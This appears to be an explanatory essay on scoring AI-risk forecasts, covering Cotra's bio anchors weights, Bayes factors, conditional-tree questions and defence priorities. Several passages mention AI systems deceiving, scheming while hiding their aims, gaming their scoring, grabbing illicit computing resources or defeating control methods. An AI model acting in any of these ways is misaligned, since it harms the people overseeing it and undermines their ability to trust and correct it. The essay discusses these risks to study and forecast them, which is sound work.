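An excuse is fair if the forecaster gave it some probability beforehand. *AI 2027* had given a later date before Sacks wrote, so "It's still on its way" was a fair reply to him. It would be a poor reply from someone who had expected a runaway leader by 2025 and never mentioned a later date.

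### A forecast that published its weights

One well-known AI forecast stated its weights in advance, so outsiders can check what happened to them. Ajeya Cotra wrote *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that funded work on AI safety. She asked when somebody would be able to afford to train "transformative AI", meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Her hypotheses are about timing, not danger, so they don't belong to either camp, but changes in their weights can be tracked the same way.

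Nobody knew how much computation the training would take. Cotra weighted six hypotheses, most of them based on the human brain or its history. The central estimates in the table come from Epoch AI's *Grokking Bioanchors* and are measured in basic arithmetic operations. The "horizon" is roughly how long a system must work before it can tell whether a change has made it better or worse.

| Hypothesis about the training needed | Operations | Weight |
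|---|---|---|
| About what a brain does while a person grows up | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| A brain-sized network with a horizon of seconds or minutes | 10³² | 20% |
| A system with as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| A brain-sized network with a horizon of hours or days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| A brain-sized network with a horizon of months or years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| About what all animal brains did over the course of evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
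| More than any of these | not estimated | 10% |

Cotra had already used evidence to adjust some of these. She reasoned that if a small amount of computation were enough to train such a system, some company would probably have done so by 2020. None had, which ruled out about 30% of the range that the "growing up" hypothesis had allowed and about 10% of the range for the shortest horizon. She lowered the credibility of each hypothesis in proportion.

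The last row is a catch-all for surprises that would delay transformative AI. Cotra assumed that if training needed more computation than evolution had used, it wouldn't arrive this century. She set aside no separate probability for a surprise that would make it arrive sooner. The combined forecast had a median of 2052.

Two years later, in *Two-year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra (2022) raised her probability of transformative AI by 2036 from 15% to 35%. She calculated a Bayes factor of 3.05 from the change in odds, which means that what she had seen and thought about since 2020 must have been about three times as likely if transformative AI was coming by 2036 as if it wasn't.

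Most of that came from thinking rather than news. Her most important reason was that she now pictured a lower bar. In 2020 she had imagined a system that could do nearly everything a remote worker does, especially in science. By 2022 she thought automating most of AI research would be enough, because the resulting systems could soon automate the rest. She also thought such systems might not need to learn new skills as efficiently as people do, which made short horizons more plausible. Progress on some benchmarks had been faster than forecasters expected, but she wasn't sure how much that should count.

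Cotra lowered the bar, which is almost literally moving the goalposts, but she announced the change and gave her reasons. Anyone scoring her original forecast should use the original bar and treat the 35% as a new forecast.

Cotra also added a seventh hypothesis, "GPT-N", in which scaling up language models to about the size of a brain is nearly enough. She wrote that she had thought of this before but had found it less salient. The 2020 report contains enough detail to check this claim, which hindsight could have distorted. The report spread the 20% for the shortest horizon evenly, on a logarithmic scale, between 1 and 1,000 seconds. Language models are at the bottom of that range, at about one second. If everything from 1 to 10 seconds counts as GPT-N, the new hypothesis already had a third of the 20%, or about 7%. The 2020 forecast deserves credit for only that 7%, whatever weight Cotra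 gave the idea later.

Cotra acknowledged that a large revision would make people think less of her earlier judgement, which gave her a reason to move too slowly. She said there was also pressure to move her dates earlier, because most of her friends and colleagues expected AI soon, and she constantly heard that her dates were too late and hardly ever that they were too early.

### The mistake the weights couldn't fix

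By 2026 the Bio Anchors forecast looked about twenty years too late, and the weights had little to do with it. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* reports that giving all the weight to the hypothesis with a horizon of hours or days hardly changes the estimates, because the higher and lower ones cancel out. Scott Alexander couldn't tell whether this was the method working as intended or just luck. He had found something similar in 2022, in Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors*, when changing the weights and several other inputs moved the median only from 2052 to about 2065.

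The main error was in a number that all six hypotheses shared. Cotra had assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30% more efficient each year, but the actual figure was about 200%. She had based her estimate mainly on one study of image recognition, and said she had spent less time on this part of the forecast than on any other. With smaller errors included, the computation effectively available to AI companies grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had forecast. Over five years, that difference compounds to a factor of about 230, nearly as large as the gap between a horizon of days and a horizon of years. A later version of the model with corrected growth rates points to 2030.

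Reweighting could not have fixed this, because every hypothesis contained the same mistake. A critic called Nostalgebraist had pointed out that the forecast depended on one or two numbers, and mentioned the one for algorithms almost in passing. A camp can have the same weakness if all its sub-scenarios share an assumption, such as how quickly companies adopt new tools. Its members may then feel well hedged when they aren't.

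Eliezer Yudkowsky's criticism of Cotra's forecast raises the goalposts question again. He distrusted the whole method and expected somebody to discover a new approach to AI that would make the calculation irrelevant. As of early 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten, that hadn't happened. But Yudkowsky had also argued that if current methods were going to take until the 2050s, people would find better ones first, so AI would arrive sooner than Cotra thought either way. Alexander gives him credit for this, and Yudkowsky deserves some because he made the argument in advance. It's hard to say how much, because a forecast that allows for two scenarios should get the average of their scores, and Yudkowsky gave few numbers from which to calculate it. Cotra's forecast has been much easier to criticize because she gave so many.

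### When the conclusion stays and the arguments change

The concerned camp never published weights for its early arguments. In *A shift in arguments for AI risk*, Adamczewski (2019) tried to reconstruct how those arguments had changed. Early arguments, especially in Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, combined the difficulty of alignment with a sudden jump in AI's abilities. The jump mattered a great deal because it explained how a single system could gain a decisive advantage over everyone else, why people wouldn't be able to solve alignment by trial and error, and why a system might behave well until it was too late to stop it.

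By 2019, prominent arguments no longer depended on a sudden jump in AI progress. Paul Christiano and Katja Grace argued that misaligned AI could push human values aside even if progress was gradual. Others worried about misuse, war between great powers, or competition that erodes what people value. Adamczewski thought the newer arguments were generally less detailed than the old ones, and the risks unrelated to alignment were rarely existential in scale. He wanted people to say which argument actually motivated them, though he didn't accuse anyone of bad faith.

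In one of several replies on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety researchers, a reader suggested that the group's membership had changed more than individual members' views had. According to this reader, some people who already worried about misuse in 2010 had since come to count as part of the group. The same reader noted that the old and new arguments don't divide neatly, since some early worries had nothing to do with sudden growth, and the newer worry about arms races partly depends on it.

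Another reply defended the conclusion directly, arguing that without a jump, the gap between AI and people matters, not the gap between one AI and the next. One objection was that people could then fix misalignment early, while systems are still weak. The reader answered that misalignment might be easy to see but hard to fix, and that people might keep a slightly misaligned system if it was useful enough. The reader still expected humanity to cope, mostly out of a general faith in its ability to deal with problems.

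If the membership changed, nobody needs to have moved the goalposts. But an individual who stopped expecting a sudden jump and kept the same estimate of risk should be able to explain why. Suppose they once gave a jump a 50% chance, with a 40% risk of catastrophe if it happened and 10% if progress was gradual. Their total was 25%. If they now give a jump only a 20% chance, the total should fall to 16%. If they still put the risk from a jump at 40%, they can keep the total at 25% only by raising the risk from gradual progress from 10% to about 21%. Christiano's and Grace's arguments may justify that increase, but the person should be able to say what made gradual progress look twice as dangerous.

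Sceptical arguments have changed too, though nobody has traced the change as Adamczewski did for the other side. Melanie Mitchell relied on slow progress in the 2023 debate, and *AI as Normal Technology* relied on slow adoption two years later. Mitchell didn't write that paper, so the difference isn't evidence that anyone switched arguments. The sceptics in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study can't have switched much, because they had put little weight on a permanent stall.

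A sceptic who did expect a stall faces the same question as the concerned person who gave up the jump. Suppose they saw no risk under a stall and a 2% risk otherwise. If they gave a stall a 70% chance, their total risk was 0.6%. Once the chance of a stall falls to 18%, as in the programming example, their total should rise to about 1.6%, even if they never consider joining the other camp. If they still say 0.6%, they must now think powerful AI is less than half as dangerous as they used to believe, and AI's progress at programming gives them no reason to think so.

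## What evidence would move people between camps, and how can a claim of vindication be checked?

Readers can check a claim of victory with the same bookkeeping that shows whether someone has moved the goalposts. When somebody says that a new result proves their side right, there are six things to do:

1. Name the sub-scenario that predicted the result, and find out how much weight it had in its camp beforehand.
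2. Work out the camp's overall probability for the result, averaging over all its sub-scenarios.
3. Do the same for the rival camp.
4. Divide the first average by the second to get the Bayes factor.
5. Ask who picked this result, out of how many, and whether it repeats evidence already counted.
6. Decide separately how much credit the person who made the prediction deserves.

In an invented example, a result that happened had a 90% chance under one camp's sub-scenario and a 35% chance under the rival camp's view. The sub-scenario's supporters claim evidence of 2.6 to 1 (90 ÷ 35). But the sub-scenario had only 20% of its camp's weight, and the result had a 30% chance under the rest. The camp's overall probability was 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 30% = 42%, so the evidence for the camp is 42 ÷ 35, or 1.2 to 1. An onlooker who started with even odds should go to 55% for that camp, rather than the 72% implied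 by the supporters' claim.

The sub-scenario's weight within the camp rises from 20% to 43%. Its supporters have won an argument mostly with others in their own camp, who had thought the result even less likely than the opposing camp did.

Even a factor of 1.2 can mislead if someone chose the result because it was favourable. If the event had not happened, the rival camp would have gained by a factor of 1.12. Suppose ten such questions were resolved and the event happened in four of them. If the questions are independent, the four successes multiply to a factor of 2.1 in the camp's favour, but including the six failures reduces it to 1.05.

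The scoring of *AI 2027* shows how much the choice of measure can matter. Its authors estimated that progress overall was at 65% of the predicted pace. A critic on the blog Second Thoughts argued that the most important part of the forecast was how much AI speeds up its own development, which by the authors' estimate had reached only 17% of the predicted level. One author replied that nobody can observe this speed-up directly, and that the figure was low mostly because they had changed their minds about how large the speed-up was when the scenario began. The critic picked the measure closest to what divides the camps, but the author is right that it is also the least reliable. The best way to prevent such disputes is to agree on the measure before anyone has seen the scores.

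The forecaster who gave the result 90% outscored the rival camp by 2.6 to 1 and the rest of her own camp by 3 to 1. That is a reason to listen to her next forecast on a similar subject, but a weak reason to adopt her view of how the century will go. In the 2022 tournament, for example, the experts beat the superforecasters on AI but not overall.

### What a discriminating question looks like

A question separates the camps well if nearly all of one camp's sub-scenarios make the event likely and nearly all of the other's make it unlikely. Suppose every concerned sub-scenario gives the event a probability of at least 60% and every sceptical one gives it at most 10%. If the event happens, the Bayes factor in favour of the concerned camp is at least 6, however people weight the sub-scenarios within each camp. If it doesn't happen, the Bayes factor in favour of the sceptics is at least 2.25. The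 invented example of a national blackout came close to this.

Many events that people will surely argue about don't pass this test. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey of May and June 2026, the median expert gave a 62% chance that by 2050 AI would cause an event that killed at least 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The median superforecaster gave 70%. Such an event would therefore favour the superforecasters' view by about 1.1 to 1, even though their 2022 counterparts put the risk of extinction far below the experts' figure. Some people will nonetheless say it proves that the worriers were right.

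The pace of AI progress looks more likely to move people between camps. The same survey asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of the world's people within five years. The median expert put the risk of this by 2100 at 2% if AI progress up to 2030 is slow and 10% if it is rapid. A move from 2% to 10% would take a typical expert from near the sceptical view to serious worry. This seems to conflict with the sceptics of 2023, who said that news about capabilities would hardly affect them, but they were asked about reliable programming, while the "rapid" scenario describes AI that matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work.

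*AI 2027* and *AI as Normal Technology* predict different futures, and in Asterisk's exchange the two sides said they were developing joint measures to tell those futures apart. Narayanan and Kapoor already accept that recursive self-improvement would count against their normal-technology view, but a good test also needs a threshold. Unless the two sides agree in advance how large a speed-up counts, one will read a figure like METR's 1.9 for Anthropic as self-improvement and the other will read it as better tools.

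### Conditional trees

In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tried to find informative questions systematically. They interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. Interviewees gave their probability that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, then traced a path towards it. For each of three dates on that path, they named an event that had at least a 10% chance and would raise their estimate a lot. The result is a tree in which each branch shows the risk after a series of events. The researchers turned these events into 75 precise questions.

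Sceptical superforecasters rated some of the interview questions and the most popular AI questions on two public forecasting sites. On average, they rated the interview questions due by 2030 nine times as informative about extinction as the popular ones. Popular questions about AI films and chess scored close to zero. The figure of nine is rough, because only seven or eight people did the rating and the sites weren't trying to find informative questions.

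A question can be informative about extinction but do little to distinguish between the camps. The Bayes factors in the table come from treating each group's average forecast as its camp's overall probability; McCaslin and colleagues did not calculate them.

| Event by 2030 | Concerned experts | Sceptical superforecasters | Factor if it happens | Factor if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems shut many people out of their money, voting, travel, the internet, housing or jobs | 37% | 16% | 2.3 for concerned | 1.3 for sceptics |
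| A leading company's AI behaves deceptively | 66% | 32% | 2.1 for concerned | 2.0 for sceptics |
| AI does a lot of buying on its own | 54% | 35% | 1.5 for concerned | 1.4 for sceptics |
| Deep-learning revenue doubles every two years | 17% | 33% | 1.9 for sceptics | 1.2 for concerned |
| Experts think extinction-level pathogens will be feasible and cheap | 25% | 39% | 1.6 for sceptics | 1.2 for concerned |

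None of these factors is above 2.3. Only four or five experts answered each question, so some of the differences are probably noise. For example, it would be odd if booming revenue were really evidence against the view that powerful AI is coming.

The deception question looks the most useful, since either answer would shift an onlooker's estimate by a factor of two. But its wording is loose. A "yes" only requires a leading company to report that one of its best systems was "deceptive", so an admission in a technical report counts as much as deception that does serious harm. The Hugging Face break-in may already be enough for a "yes", and anyone who has updated on the break-in shouldn't update again when somebody resolves the question.

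The question about shutting people out was the most informative one due by 2030 for both groups. Among the superforecasters, this was largely because of one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would raise their estimate of extinction risk from 0.1% to 10% if it happened.

Seven of the superforecasters also considered every combination of four events: the mass exclusion, the cheap pathogens, more than a million unintended deaths from AI followed by a weak response, and a developer having to shut down an expensive system that had sought power. If all four happened, the group's average estimate would rise from 0.94% to about 10%. The concerned experts would also reach about 10%, down from about 17%, but in the opposite case, where 2050 arrived and no developer had needed to shut down such a system.

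People can also move for reasons nobody listed. Between July 2023 and the spring of 2024, long before any of the questions came due, two of the seven superforecasters roughly quadrupled their estimates, one from 0.1% to 0.4% and the other from 1% to 4.2%. The other five didn't change theirs.

Metaculus' *Conditional Trees* (2024), a series on a public forecasting site, lets anyone forecast the four most informative questions and say how each answer would change the risk of extinction. A shared list of questions is limited because people who disagree often divide the problem up differently. *Conditional forecasting as model parameterization*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests borrowing the other person's breakdown, filling in your own probabilities and seeing what result they give. Koçak and colleagues' method takes less work to find candidate questions, since it uses what people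 have already said in public.

### Can an hour of argument do it?

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the sceptics in the 2023 study typically weren't persuaded by theoretical arguments but would respond to real demonstrations of dangerous capabilities. People who are new to the subject may be easier to persuade. For *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed an audience at Harvard in March 2026. Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke for 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, before the audience asked questions. Of the roughly 180 people there, 89 estimated the risk both before and after the event.

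| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% |

The average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Kestin and Soares report a likelihood ratio of 3,734 to 1 for an upward shift. They use the best-member rule again, comparing an even chance of moving up or down with whichever chance fits the answers best. Averaging over all possible chances, equally weighted, gives 588 to 1, which is still overwhelming. The ratio for the experts' downward shift was 4 to 1. The same correction cuts it to about 1.3 to 1, which is almost no evidence, because only two experts moved.

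The answers rose, but it's hard to say why. There was no control group, the speaker and the moderator wrote the paper, and the audience had chosen to attend a talk with an alarming title. Some people may have felt they ought to report more worry, and the study can't show whether the change lasted. It makes sense that newcomers moved furthest, since experts had presumably taken the arguments into account years ago. But newcomers might move just as far in the other direction after an hour with a good sceptic. Until someone tests that, we can't tell how much of the change came from the strength of the argument and how much from the audience's openness. The median attendee had also put the risk at about 50% before Soares spoke, so many of those who moved were already worried.

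### Which defences to build

Even if nobody changes camps, the weights people within a camp give to different scenarios still matter, because different scenarios call for different defences. Developers need secure test environments and scoring that AI systems can't cheat to guard against task-driven misbehaviour. They also need ways to find out what a system is aiming at when it behaves well, in case it is hiding a scheme.

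In the invented numbers for the Hugging Face break-in, task-driven misbehaviour rose from 40% to 63% of the concerned camp's weight, and hidden scheming fell from 30% to 14%. The probability of catastrophe was 25% under task-driven misbehaviour and 50% under hidden scheming. The table shows how much the concerned camp's risk estimate would fall if a defence halved the danger from one of them.

| Defence | Reduction before the break-in | Reduction after |
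|---|---|---|
| Halves the danger from task-driven misbehaviour | 5.0 points | 7.8 points |
| Halves the danger from hidden scheming | 7.5 points | 3.5 points |

The break-in reversed the order of priority, although it changed the odds between the camps by less than one bit. Scheming is still worth working on, since it remains the deadlier of the two risks and the harder to see coming. Priorities also depend on what a defence costs and how much it can achieve. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* helps here because it gives ratings with and without countermeasures. Its experts also judged how vulnerable 14 industries and seven kinds of actor were to each risk, and who should be responsible for reducing it.

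Some defences are worth building under almost any weighting of the camps. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, forecasters most often expected the first major harm to come from AI errors in critical infrastructure or from cyberattacks. Sceptics have as much reason as anyone to protect a power grid. In Asterisk's exchange, both sides wanted independent audits, protection for whistleblowers, and governments that watch for a secret intelligence explosion. Neither side wanted today's AI to have autonomous control of critical systems.

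They disagreed about how long such measures will be enough. *AI 2027* predicts that methods of controlling misaligned AI will fail as systems become increasingly superhuman, so it treats solving alignment as extremely important. Narayanan and Kapoor think other controls will help manage AI's impact. Someone who now gives more weight to a fast takeoff therefore has a reason to put more money into alignment research, while someone who now gives more weight to gradual loss of control has a reason to put more into limiting what companies hand over to AI.

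### What if nobody can supply the numbers?

All of this requires likelihoods, and some critics doubt that anyone can provide meaningful ones. Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability mixes up randomness with ignorance. Suppose you have seen only three faces of a die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those faces, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But only one face in six definitely has a star, so the evidence for a star, which Lohn calls Belief, is 1/6. As many as four faces could have one, so its Plausibility, meaning what the evidence against it leaves open, is 4/6. The gap between the two is due to ignorance about the three unseen faces.

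Lohn suggests describing an expert's view of catastrophe with three numbers that add up to 1: certainty that it will happen, certainty that it won't, and ignorance. The probability is the first number divided by the sum of the first two. On this account, the groups in the 2023 study could have disagreed less than it seemed:

| | Certainty for | Certainty against | Ignorance | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
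| Sceptics | 0.0005 | 0.4995 | 0.5 | 0.1% |
| Concerned | 0.0005 | 0.0015 | 0.998 | 25% |

Both groups would have the same Belief in catastrophe and would disagree only about the case against it and how much they don't know. Nobody asked the groups for these numbers, so this is only a possibility. The example also shows a weakness of the formula, which produces a probability of 25% for people who are 99.8% ignorant. It's hard to see why they should choose that over 50%.

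Combining experts' estimates causes more trouble. If two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of catastrophe and ignorant about the rest, their combined Belief is 32%. If they instead assign the rest to no catastrophe, it is 3% or 4%, depending on the rule for handling conflict. Lohn concedes that this variety is an important shortcoming, and that experts would still be trying to "quantify the unknowable". The paper's practical advice is easier to accept. It recommends that policymakers keep asking for a probability, but also ask separately how strong the evidence is for and against the outcome.

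The LessWrong essay *unprecedented catastrophes have non canonical probabilities* argues that present evidence can't be used to choose between rival models. It also makes the more radical objection that "doom" may not be a well-defined event. People often define existential catastrophe as the permanent loss of humanity's potential, but no finite record can confirm that the loss is permanent, because humanity might still recover later. Any workable test will therefore misclassify some futures, and people with different world views will choose different tests.

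That is a good objection to the word "permanent", but forecasters can mostly avoid the problem by asking about something observable with a deadline, such as the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, or a population below 5,000 before 2100, the definition McCaslin and colleagues used. However, these questions leave out futures in which people survive but never regain control, which many in the concerned camp fear most.

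The essay says that the evidence leaves a range, which agreed precursors could narrow. It doesn't conclude that one number is as good as another. One precursor it suggests is an AI system acquiring $100 million of illicit computing resources by itself. If the rivals also gave this event very different probabilities, whether it will happen would be a discriminating question.

Ranges are often enough to check a claim of vindication. In the invented case at the start of this section, suppose people could agree only that the successful sub-scenario had between 10% and 30% of its camp's weight, and that the result had a probability of 80% to 95% under that sub-scenario, 20% to 40% under the rest of the camp's sub-scenarios, and 25% to 45% under the rival camp's view. The camp's overall probability for the result is then between 26% and 56.5%, and the Bayes factor could be anything from 1.7 in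 the rival's favour to 2.3 in the camp's. These ranges don't settle which camp the result helped, but the claimed factor of 2.6 is too high for every combination of values within them.

A question on which the camps' forecasts differ widely is much more reliable. If one camp gives an event a probability between 50% and 90% and the other gives it between 2% and 10%, the event happening would favour the first camp by at least 5 to 1 and perhaps by as much as 45 to 1. People could still argue about the size of the update, but not its direction.
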